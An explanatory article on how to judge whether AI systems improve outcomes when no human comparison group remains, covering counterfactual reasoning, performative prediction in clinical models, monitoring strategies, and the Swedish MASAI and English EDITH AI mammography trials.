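# Judging whether AI improves outcomes once no human comparison group remains

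## What is lost when no one does the task without AI

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read medical scans, write software, screen payments and drive cars. To find out whether such a system improves results, researchers usually compare two groups of cases over the same period. People handle one group with the AI or leave it to the AI entirely, and handle the other, called the human comparison arm, without it. Under universal use, the AI handles every case or influences how people handle it, so the human comparison arm no longer exists. A doctor who reads the AI's suggestion and overrules it does not restore this arm, because the suggestion has already entered the decision. Researchers can still record results, but those results don't show how the same cases would have gone without the AI.

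### What the comparison group supplied

*E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the US medicines regulator, the FDA, says the one major purpose of a control group is to separate the outcomes a treatment caused from those caused by the course of the disease, people's expectations or other treatment. According to the FDA, this usually requires a concurrent control group, drawn from the same population and treated in a defined way over the same period. An earlier group of patients is enough only in the unusual case where the illness runs a predictable course.

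The control group stands in for the counterfactual outcome: what would have happened to the same cases at the same time without the AI. *The role of causal inference in health services research II* works this out for a programme meant to cut hospital readmissions. The programme's effect is a difference between two probabilities, and the same form serves for an AI and deaths:

effect of the AI = P(death if every patient has the AI) − P(death if the same patients do not)

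A hospital that uses the AI everywhere can observe the left-hand term but not the other, the deaths that would have occurred without the AI. No single patient can both receive a treatment and go without it, which *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* calls by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Randomisation gets round this for groups by letting chance decide which cases get the AI. Because the assignment doesn't depend on how sick a patient is, or on anything else about them, with enough patients the only systematic difference between the two groups is the AI. This holds even for things nobody thought to measure. Deaths in the group without the AI then estimate the missing term.

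Records from before AI supply some of the same information. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) treats such records as a trial with only a control arm, and computes limits on how an untested alert system would affect outcomes. When the system raises no alert, care is unchanged, so the old outcomes still apply. When it raises one, the paper assumes only that a correct alert leaves patients no worse off and a wrong one no better off. The limits therefore widened as the system raised more alerts. Once everyone uses AI, new data resemble a trial with only a treatment arm, and the more the AI changes care, the less precisely the old records can limit estimates of its effect.

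### An improvement that conceals harm

Secular trends also confuse the comparison. These are changes in outcomes that have causes other than the AI, such as a new drug or a change in who falls ill. *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions* (Chen, Hemming and colleagues, 2015) collects examples from hospital medicine. In 1993 the Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston began a programme to make common, expensive operations more efficient, and patients' stays got shorter. Stays also got shorter in neighbouring hospitals without the programme, and the average American hospital stay fell from 9.1 days in 1990 to 7.0 in 1999. MERIT, a randomised trial, tested emergency teams for deteriorating patients. In hospitals with the new teams, the combined count of cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive-care admissions and unexpected deaths fell by 0.39 per 1,000 admissions. In hospitals without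 them it fell by 1.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). Without the control hospitals, both programmes would have looked successful. Chen and colleagues do not conclude that the programmes were useless, because a general improvement can leave little room for a programme's own effect to show.

Suppose 5.0% of patients with some condition die in a hospital where people make the treatment decisions. The hospital then has an AI make these decisions for every such patient, and deaths fall to 4.4%. In the same months, a new drug comes on the market. Human doctors would have used it well and brought deaths down to 4.2%, but the AI prescribes it too rarely because its developers trained it on records older than the drug. For every 100,000 patients, the hospital records 600 fewer deaths than before, even though the AI has caused 200 more than there would have been under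 human doctors. The hospital cannot detect this harm from its own death rates.

Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, graph much the same situation. Outcomes were already improving before a system launched, and although they are better on average afterward, they are worse than if the earlier trend had continued. Comparing outcomes with that extended trend is better than simply comparing them before and after the launch. But it would not separate the AI's effect from the drug's in the invented hospital, because both arrived together and the earlier trend reflects neither.

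More data would not help either. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true differences that fit the data, allowing for chance, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. With 100,000 patients before the change and 100,000 after, the interval for the fall in the death rate runs from about 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, well above zero. But the interval allows only for chance in who died, not for any effect of the drug. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that readers often overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value, and they could easily make that mistake with a large before-and-after study.

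Suppose instead that the hospital had kept a randomised human arm, with 10,000 patients in each group, and that death rates were 4.4% with AI and 4.2% without it. The interval for the AI's excess deaths would run from about −0.4 to +0.8 percentage points, which rules out neither harm nor benefit. This result would not establish "no difference". *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) explains that a study may miss a difference because it had too few patients. To show non-inferiority, meaning that a new method is good enough, researchers fix in advance the largest shortfall they would accept, called the margin, and then check that even the unfavourable end of the interval stays within it.

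If the margin is half a percentage point, the trial with 10,000 patients per group cannot show non-inferiority, because its interval reaches 0.8. With 100,000 per group, the interval narrows to roughly 0.02 to 0.38, and the AI passes as non-inferior even though the same interval shows that it does worse than the doctors. Axelsson points out that both findings can be true, because a real difference may still be smaller than the margin the researchers chose. Whoever chose the margin judged whether 200 extra deaths in 100,000 are tolerable.

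### Three questions that go by the name of monitoring

Someone who monitors an AI may want to know whether it does better than people would now do without it, whether it is getting worse over time, or whether a new version beats the old one. Only the first question requires a comparison group of people working without AI. A hospital can check for deterioration by comparing this year's results with last year's, though long-term trends unrelated to the AI can mislead here too. It can compare versions by randomly assigning patients to one or the other, which doesn't require anyone to work without AI.

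An AI can avoid deteriorating, and improve when updated, yet still produce worse outcomes than doctors would. Suppose 4.4% of patients die under the invented AI in each of three years, with conditions otherwise unchanged, and an update lowers this to 4.3% in a randomised comparison with the old version. Patients would still do better with the doctors, under whom 4.2% would die.

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for hospitals. Performance monitoring tracks measures such as the model's accuracy and the number of alerts it raises, while clinical impact monitoring tracks deaths, lengths of stay and adverse events among patients exposed to the model. Both are distinct from formal research that estimates cause and effect. Clinical impact monitoring has no comparison with what would have happened without the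 AI, so it can signal that a benefit may be fading but cannot show whether the AI caused any change in outcomes. Good performance figures cannot show this either. A model can remain accurate while staff stop acting on its alerts, and when staff do act, they may change the outcome the model predicted.

### Accuracy, process measures and outcomes

A claim that an AI "works" may rest on its accuracy (how often its answers match a reference answer), on process measures such as how quickly staff reached a diagnosis, or on outcomes such as whether the patient lived, the software ran or the car crashed. People want the system for its outcomes, but the medical literature has little evidence on them. The systematic review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* sorted 20 studies by the furthest point they measured. Three went no further than accuracy, 13 reached process measures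 and four reached clinical actions that followed the AI's recommendations. None measured patients' health afterwards, although one had enrolled 30,405 people in working conditions where follow-up was feasible. In skin cancer, *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* found only one study in which process improvements led to a clinically important result, a reduction in unnecessary biopsies or excisions.

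A better process does not guarantee a better outcome. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of patients who had an emergency procedure to open a blocked heart artery. Treatment times shortened after the AI was introduced, but the combined rate of death, heart-failure admission and non-fatal heart attack over one year did not significantly improve. By the reasoning about non-inferiority above, this does not prove that the AI had no benefit for these patients, but the shorter treatment times cannot be taken as evidence that it saved lives.

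Test scores are even less direct evidence of how patients fare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for an AI, does not randomise people and so cannot support causal conclusions about effects on them. Benchmarks often lack a human score as well. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), no physicians took the test under the same conditions, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

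### Why expert review loses its value as a standard

When outcomes are scarce or slow to arrive, organisations ask experts to check the AI's work. This works well while the experts know better than the system. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from the opposite case, in which humans become "poor proxies for ground truth", that is, for the correct answer.

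If an expert gets a yes-or-no diagnosis wrong 10% of the time and we score an AI against the expert's answers, a flawless AI scores 90%, because it loses a mark wherever the expert erred. An AI that also errs 10% of the time, independently of the expert, scores 82%. An AI that copies every one of the expert's mistakes scores 100%. The score is a rough guide to quality only up to the expert's level, beyond which an AI scores higher by copying the expert's mistakes than by avoiding them.

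In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, the AI was right in 174 of the 319 readings on which it disagreed with consultants, 238 of 380 with senior residents and 560 of 838 with junior residents. Treating a consultant's disagreement as proof of an AI error would have been wrong slightly more often than right, and a junior resident's disagreement was a worse guide. The consultants' review still had value, because they were right in the other 145 readings.

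Adding reviewers helps only if they agree for good reasons. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rating the same AI-written research plan on lung cancer differed, on average, by more than the systems being compared did. The choice of answer key can matter as much as the choice of reviewer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that AI help significantly improved non-expert annotators' accuracy when the researchers scored them against a dataset's original labels. Against a consensus of independent radiologists, the gain was small and not significant, and the study could not settle which key was closer to the truth. Grading can also be circular. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study of cats and dogs in which the AI's own reading counted towards the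 consensus used to grade it. Without pathology or long-term outcomes, nobody could tell which readings were right. Using a second AI as the grader does not solve this problem, because it may share biases with the system it grades.

Fluri and colleagues offer a partial remedy by looking for contradictions. They found that a chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions, and that GPT-4, a language model, forecast sports records that got worse in later years. A reviewer can catch such mistakes without knowing the right answer, but the method can't show that a system is free of errors, because a system can be consistent and wrong. Reviewers can also judge a system by its outcomes, since they can check whether a patient is alive a year later without understanding why the AI chose the treatment. The further a system surpasses its reviewers, the more they have to rely on outcomes,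 and the missing comparison arm weakens that kind of judgement most.

### Superhuman compared with whom

Anyone who relies on the premise that an AI outperforms humans still has to show it for each task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) notes that the human baseline might be average physicians or expert ones, generalists or subspecialists. An AI could outperform average physicians but do worse than subspecialists. Its performance can also depend on the setting. Fosset and colleagues describe research on models that predict antipsychotic treatment outcomes in schizophrenia, where a model could do well in the setting that produced its training data but little better than chance elsewhere.

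Showing that an AI outperforms people therefore requires a comparison group of people who do the same task in the same setting without it. That group can be lost in three ways. First, everyone may adopt the AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 specialists who run trials of AI assistance and heard that the tools are already so embedded in everyday work that a realistic control condition is hard to define. Second, people may refuse to work without the AI, as METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found among software developers. Third, human skills may change, so that people who stop using the AI no longer perform as they would have if it had never arrived. A trial can then still include people working without the AI, but it compares the AI with people whose skills the AI has already changed.

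## Why outcome records alone cannot show whether the AI helps

An AI's effect on patients is the difference between their risk of a bad outcome with the AI and their risk without it. A hospital that uses the AI for every patient can't get the risk without it from its own records alone, however many it collects, even if they include each patient's age and test results, the AI's output, the treatment staff gave and what happened afterwards.

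### Two risks, only one observed

Let r₀(x) be the risk of a bad outcome for patients with characteristics x (age, blood pressure and so on) when people treat them without the AI, and r₁(x) the risk for the same patients with it. The AI's effect on them is r₁(x) − r₀(x), which is negative if the AI prevents bad outcomes. When the AI is used for every patient, the hospital observes only r₁(x). Suppose 10% of some group of patients have a bad outcome with the AI in use. Without it, the risk might have been 40%, in which case the AI prevents 30 bad outcomes per 100 patients, or 10%, in which case it makes no difference, or 5%, in which case it causes five per 100. The records would be identical in each case. Because the risk without the AI could be anything from 0% to 100%, the records show only that the effect is between −90 and +10 percentage points. Statisticians call such an effect "not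 identifiable" from the data, and records from more patients would not narrow the range.

Comparing patients within the records doesn't show whether the AI helps either. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) treats the deployment of a predictive model as a causal intervention. A patient's characteristics affect the outcome both directly and through the prediction that staff receive. To separate these two effects, a researcher would need patients with the same characteristics and different predictions, but a fixed model gives the same prediction to all patients with the same characteristics. There is a partial exception when staff act only on scores above a cut-off. Patients just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so comparing them can show how an alert affects patients near the cut-off, but not other patients.

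### A prediction that looks wrong because it worked

Suppose an AI correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, if staff get no warning. Without the AI, staff would notice these patients too late and 400 would develop sepsis. With the warning, staff treat all 1,000 early and only 100 develop it. An analyst who later compares the 400 predicted cases with the 100 that occurred would wrongly conclude that the AI badly exaggerates risk. The records would be the same if the true risk had been 10% all along and the treatment had done nothing.

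Now the developers retrain the AI on these records, and it learns that such patients have a 10% risk. If staff treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, they leave the next 1,000 untreated and 400 develop sepsis. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues warn in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* that a model trained on past patients can class high-risk patients as low-risk, because its predictions include the benefit of the treatment those past patients received. They add that updating a successful model makes the problem worse, and argue that a model meant to guide treatment should predict the "treatment-naïve" risk, meaning the risk if nobody intervenes.

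Sperrin and colleagues were replying to Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, who had pointed out that when staff respond to a model's predictions, they may change how often the outcome occurs. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt gave the general problem its name, performative prediction, in 2020. A performative effect is a change in the predicted outcome brought about by acting on the prediction. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of this research, set out the formal version. Machine learning usually assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution that arises once people act on a model with parameters θ, and define the model's performative risk as

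PR(θ) = E<sub>z∼D(θ)</sub>[ℓ(z; θ)]

Here z is a case, ℓ is the size of the model's error on it, and E means the average. "Risk" means average error, not a patient's chance of falling ill. The model appears in the formula twice, so a new version can score better either because it predicts better or because it changes what happens to people. A hospital that checks its AI after launch estimates PR(θ) on patients the AI has already influenced. Patients treated without any model would come from a different distribution, which the hospital no longer samples. Kim and Perdomo (2022) remark in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* that accuracy "can be a paradoxical notion" in this situation.

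Treating the patients a model flags can greatly distort its measured accuracy. In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published model that works on hospital records and changed some flagged patients' records from untreated to treated. They then changed some of those patients' bad outcomes to good ones, as if the treatment had worked. The model's predictions stayed the same, but its measured accuracy dropped significantly as treatment became more common and more effective. In further simulations, raising the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points put the model's apparent sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) about 40% off its true value, and its positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the event) about 65% off. Ansari and colleagues worry that hospitals will respond to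 such figures by updating or abandoning models that work.

Another study, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, simulated what happens after such an update. According to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023), the study used data from 130,000 critical-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Michigan Medicine's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that retraining could improve a model at first and then degrade it further, because the new records no longer showed the original relationship between patients' condition and their outcomes. Using one model can also degrade models that predict something else. A sepsis model that works prevents some of the deaths that sepsis would have caused, so developers who later build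 a model to predict death will train it on altered records.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

Acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome, as in the sepsis example, or cause it. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a bank whose model rates a borrower as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost causes the default.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients whom a model gives at least a 10% chance of survival. The model, trained on records from 2015 to 2020, gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as predicted. When the developers retrain the model on newer records, transplant patients' survival looks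 even worse because the hospital has been refusing them the machine. Even if 25 in 100 such patients would have survived on ECMO, no one could tell from the new records.

A prediction model can remain accurate after deployment and still harm patients, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed. They argue that evaluators should look at a model's effect on treatment decisions and patient outcomes. Measured accuracy may fall because the AI is saving patients, or hold steady while the AI contributes to deaths.

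### A target that moves twice

The examples so far have assumed that ordinary care stayed the same while developers built the AI, but in practice it changes. Suppose the AI learns from old records in which 40% of patients with certain characteristics had a bad outcome. By the launch, better routine care alone would have reduced this to 25%. Staff then act on the AI's warnings, and the figure falls to 10%. The hospital has only the 40% from before and the 10% from after, so the AI appears to have caused the whole fall of 30 percentage points, although it caused only half of it.

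Changes in practice affect the outcome while developers are building the model, and the model affects it again once staff use it. The definition of the outcome can also change. Fosset and colleagues describe how, in 2016, international guidelines replaced a definition of sepsis based on signs of inflammation with one based on failing organs. Models trained on the older definition performed erratically against the new one.

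A short period of randomised deployment can supply the missing 25%. For some weeks around the launch, the hospital randomly selects the patients for whom staff see the AI's output. Both groups get the same up-to-date routine care, and staff define the outcome the same way for both, so the difference between them estimates the AI's effect at that time. With 100 patients in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the fall from 25% to 10% would run from about 5 to 25 percentage points. Most effects are much smaller, and a few weeks would be too short to measure a difference of a fraction of a percentage point in deaths. The estimate also goes out of date as care and the AI change, so the hospital would have to repeat the randomisation or keep a randomised holdout permanently. Ansari and colleagues object that once staff rely on the AI as part of standard care, withholding its output may put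 patients at risk.

### Monitoring the predictions instead

A hospital that can't measure the AI's effect might instead check whether its predictions are still right. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that performative effects complicate this check too. The paper's example is an algorithm that predicts each patient's risk of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, both with and without a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. Clinicians who trust the algorithm use these predictions to decide who gets an appointment. If they mostly choose patients at high predicted risk, fewer of the algorithm's positive predictions come true than should, and more of its negative predictions do.

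Feng and colleagues compare three checks a hospital can run on an algorithm. The first is whether the average share of correct predictions stays above a set level, measured separately for positive and negative predictions. The second is the same check within chosen groups of patients. The third is whether the algorithm is overconfident, meaning that its predicted risks are more extreme than the true risks in at least one group. For each check, the hospital can either use ordinary records, in which clinicians decided who got an appointment, or randomly assign patients to get an appointment or not.

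| What the hospital checks | Assumptions if it randomises appointments | Assumptions if clinicians choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of correct predictions | Every kind of patient has some chance of either option | The same, and the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome |
| Share of correct predictions in chosen groups | Every kind of patient has some chance of either option | The same, and the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome |
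| Overconfidence in any group | None of these | The records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome |

Checking the share of correct predictions requires weighting. If 90% of patients of some kind get an appointment, the hospital has to use the other 10% to estimate what would happen to the whole group without one, so it counts each of them ten times. A hospital that randomises knows these percentages because it set them. Otherwise, it has to estimate them after launch, in a preliminary study of how clinicians respond to the algorithm, before it can start monitoring. The overconfidence check needs no weights because it compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the option that patient received.

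To measure how quickly each procedure detects a decline, the researchers trained an algorithm on 5,000 simulated patients, stopped updating it, and abruptly changed the true readmission risks partway through monitoring. They tested twelve versions of this change. It affected either patients with an appointment or those without, and moved their risks by either 10 or 20 percentage points. It applied to all such patients, to those in a group the hospital was already watching, or to those in a group that only partly overlapped with that one. Each procedure was set to have a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 time points. The simulated clinicians followed the algorithm closely. When it predicted that an appointment would cut a patient's risk by 30 percentage points, the patient had an 86% chance of getting one under the paper's formula, compared with 65% in the randomised version.

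Among the procedures that corrected for the performative effect, the overconfidence check was consistently the most likely to have raised the alarm by any given time. Its lead tended to be larger when the decline was small or affected few patients. Neither of the remaining two checks was reliably better than the other. Randomising appointments sped up detection when the risks changed for patients with an appointment, because more patients got one than when clinicians decided, but slowed it when the risks changed for patients without one. Randomising made little difference to the overconfidence check.

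Feng and colleagues also tried a naive check that ignored the performative effect. It detected the change fastest when everyone was affected, but only because clinicians' use of the algorithm had already lowered its figures before anything went wrong. In other versions, it was among the slowest.

The researchers consider the overconfidence check on ordinary records a reasonable choice for this case, and it would spare the hospital from randomising. But their simulated clinicians' decisions depended only on the algorithm's predictions and chance, so the records included everything that influenced those decisions. Real clinicians also notice things about a patient that nobody writes down, and the researchers didn't test how the check performs under those conditions. The check is also so sensitive that it may raise an alarm only because the algorithm was never accurate for some small group.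 Ansari and colleagues add that procedures of this kind detect a change in performance without estimating its size.

None of these procedures measures whether the algorithm prevents readmissions. The randomised ones assign appointments by chance, but every patient still gets a prediction. An algorithm could pass all three checks in a hospital where appointments do no good. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the effect on patient outcomes may require a different kind of randomisation.

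### Adjusting for the treatments in the records

Hospitals record who received treatment, so an analyst could use those records to estimate the missing risk. The analyst would compare treated and untreated patients who look alike in the records, estimate the treatment's effect, and calculate what would have happened without treatment. This works only if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics had the same risk to begin with, an assumption called exchangeability.

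Suppose staff treat 900 of the 1,000 patients with a 40% risk of sepsis and leave the other 100 untreated because they look well at the bedside, an impression that nobody records. Sepsis develops in 8 of the untreated patients (8%) and 92 of the treated patients (just over 10%), so the treatment looks slightly harmful to the analyst. In fact, the 900 would have had 392 cases without treatment, a risk of about 44%, and the treatment prevented 300 of them. The analyst can't discover the mistake from the records because they don't show what would have happened to the 900 without treatment.

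Adding treatment to the prediction model as another variable can make its predictions worse. Ansari and colleagues explain that the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk, since sicker patients tend to get it. It would then predict higher risk for treated patients even as the treatment lowers their actual risk. Sperrin and colleagues also consider it insufficient to model interventions directly without an explicit causal framework, particularly when treatment and the patient's condition keep influencing each other over time.

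The comparison also requires some untreated patients of every kind, a condition called positivity. If staff treat all 1,000, there is no one to compare them with. Feng and colleagues note that the more accurate an algorithm is, the more likely this condition is to fail. The overconfidence check avoids this requirement only by testing predictions for the treatment patients actually received, so if everyone is treated, it cannot be used to assess their risk without treatment.

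Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that avoids some of these difficulties. They estimate the treatment's effect separately, if necessary from data that predate the AI, on the grounds that this effect often stays the same over time. They then calculate

effect of the AI = (share treated now × effect of treatment on them) − (share treated before × effect of treatment on them)

Suppose doctors used to treat 20% of patients and lowered their risk by 30 percentage points, which prevented 6 bad outcomes per 100 patients overall. With the AI, staff treat 50% and lower their risk by 20 points on average, which prevents 10. The AI's effect is 4 fewer bad outcomes per 100 patients. In simulations, the corrected accuracy figures stayed close to the true ones. But Ansari and colleagues concede that the method needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect and relies on an exchangeability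 assumption that nobody can test. It also assumes that the AI affects patients only through its alerts and the treatment they prompt. If nurses check on a patient less often because there was no alert, the calculation leaves out any resulting harm.

The bigger problem is that the formula uses the share of patients treated before the AI was introduced, whereas the counterfactual outcome depends on what doctors would do now without it. If a new blood test would by now have led them to treat the same 50% of patients anyway, the AI has prevented no bad outcomes, but the formula would still count 4 per 100 as prevented. Ansari and colleagues accept that in this situation the AI's own effect can no longer be estimated from the observed data. Their method treats the AI and the new test as one combined model, which lets them correct the accuracy figures without separating the two effects.

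Where randomisation is impossible, *AI as an intervention* recommends using such methods carefully and adding a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example with 900 treated patients, the influence would not have to be strong. The treatment looks harmful because the analyst assumes that the treated patients' risk without it would have been 8%, as in the untreated group. If that risk was 11% or higher, the treatment helped, and a doctor relying on bedside impressions could easily pick out patients who differ by that much.

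## Trials with a human comparison arm, and how that arm breaks down

A randomised trial avoids the untestable assumptions that an analyst of hospital records has to make, but it needs people who will work without the AI. Swedish researchers had such people when they tested AI in breast screening, and English researchers are relying on them for a larger trial. When METR ran a similar experiment with software developers, many no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI.

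### The Swedish mammography trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial, described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), tested whether one radiologist with AI could replace the two for most women. After women had their mammograms at four sites in southwest Sweden, a computer randomly assigned each examination to the AI group or the control group. The women and the staff who took the images did not know the assignment, but the radiologists did, because they could see the AI's output only in the AI group.

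In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher, but radiologists looked at the unmarked image first. They were told to recall women in the highest 1% of risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment.

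Radiologists therefore read every mammogram in both groups and made every decision to recall a woman. The trial compared radiologists with AI to radiologists without it, so it provides no evidence about a screening programme in which the AI clears low-risk mammograms by itself.

Of the first 80,160 women who came for screening, only 127 opted out of the trial, so hardly anyone avoided the control group. The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. The program failed to score the mammograms of 306 women in the AI group. Those mammograms got the standard reading, but the researchers still counted the women in the AI group. Moving them to the control group would have let something other than chance, such as an unusual image, affect who was in which group.

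Lång and colleagues checked the trial's safety once about 80,000 women had enrolled. They feared that a single reader might miss cancers, and could have halted the trial if detection in the AI group had dropped to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. Radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group.

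### Why the 12% reduction is not established

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't help women if the additional cancers would never have harmed them, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, but their number is still a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to appear.

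*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, January 2026) reports the result. The computer had assigned 105,934 women, of whom the researchers excluded 19. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the control group had 1.76. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, that is 82 of 53,043 women and 93 of 52,872. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

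The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group, a margin they chose with the saving in radiologists' work in mind. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed as non-inferior. Two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end past 20%, according to a standard approximation that reproduces the published interval.

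The 12% reduction in the headlines also comes from the ratio of 0.88, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The best single estimate is 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, which includes no difference. If the AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For every 100,000 women, the estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers, and The ASCO Post gives an interval from 70 fewer to 28 more. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) presents the reduction as something the AI achieved, and quotes a breast-imaging specialist who calls it a clinically relevant improvement. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, mentions the 12% but labels it nonsignificant.

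MASAI was too small to settle whether the fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 was real. By a standard calculation, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of that size. MASAI's investigators designed the trial to test non-inferiority, with superiority only as a secondary hypothesis.

One favourable difference was statistically significant. Sensitivity, here the share of all cancers that radiologists caught at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), while specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. It is tempting to take higher sensitivity as proof that fewer cancers slipped through. But sensitivity also rises when radiologists find additional cancers and the number of interval cancers stays the same. According to the position paper,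 they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If the AI group had had the control group's rate of interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) ≈ 78%

More than two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from additional cancers found at screening. Whether those women benefited depends on how their cancers would have developed if left undetected. The expert panel is optimistic because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Lång and colleagues were more guarded in the earlier safety analysis. Radiologists had found 60 in situ cancers in the AI group and 38 in the control group. These cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue, and some never cause illness. The researchers also warned that a more sensitive method may find a backlog of cancers when a programme first uses it, so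 the gain could shrink in later rounds.

The interval cancers looked less dangerous in the AI group. That group had 75 invasive interval cancers, against 89 in the comparison group, and 38 that were larger than two centimetres or more advanced, against 48. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. The counts come from the same 175 women as the main result, so they are not separate evidence for it.

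All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine, one version of the AI and mostly experienced radiologists. How far the result applies to later versions of the AI is a separate problem.

### A larger trial in England, before adoption

England's National Health Service (NHS) also has two specialists read each mammogram. It announced the start of a trial called EDITH on 23 November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* puts the trial's size at nearly 700,000 women over three years. Recruitment began at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 sites, and women take part unless they opt out.

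The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), has a slightly lower target of 660,000 women and describes three groups of equal size:

| Group | How the NHS reads the mammogram |
|---|---|
| Control | Two experts read it without AI |
| AI as second reader | One expert reads it, then the AI looks for cancers the expert may have missed |
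| AI as triage | The AI rates the likelihood of cancer first; one expert reads it if the rating is low, two if it is high |

If readers disagree about recalling a woman, a third expert or a panel decides. The expert or panel also reviews every mammogram with a very high AI score. As in Sweden, at least one person looks at every image.

EDITH's researchers randomise clinic days rather than individual women, so everyone screened at a centre on a given day has the same kind of reading. Women screened on the same day may resemble one another, and the analysis has to allow for this. The trial will therefore yield somewhat less information than if the same number of women had been randomised individually. The researchers also randomly assign one AI product to each centre. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* reports that the researchers have tested four systems for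 accuracy. A result from several products and some 30 centres should apply more widely than one from a single Swedish centre.

The two primary outcomes are the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled. The researchers regard one additional cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI, and will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. Interval cancers over the following three years are a secondary outcome, and the main analysis will come before those data are complete. If the last women enrol in late 2028, as planned in the registration, their three years will end in late 2031. The NHS may therefore have to decide on adoption knowing whether AI finds more cancers but not whether it reduces interval cancers. In MASAI, detection rose by 29%, but the fall in interval cancers could easily have been chance.

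EDITH has about 220,000 women in each group, also well below the 600,000 needed to confirm a 12% reduction at Swedish rates. The trial follows women for three years, so it should record more interval cancers, which would make up part of the shortfall.

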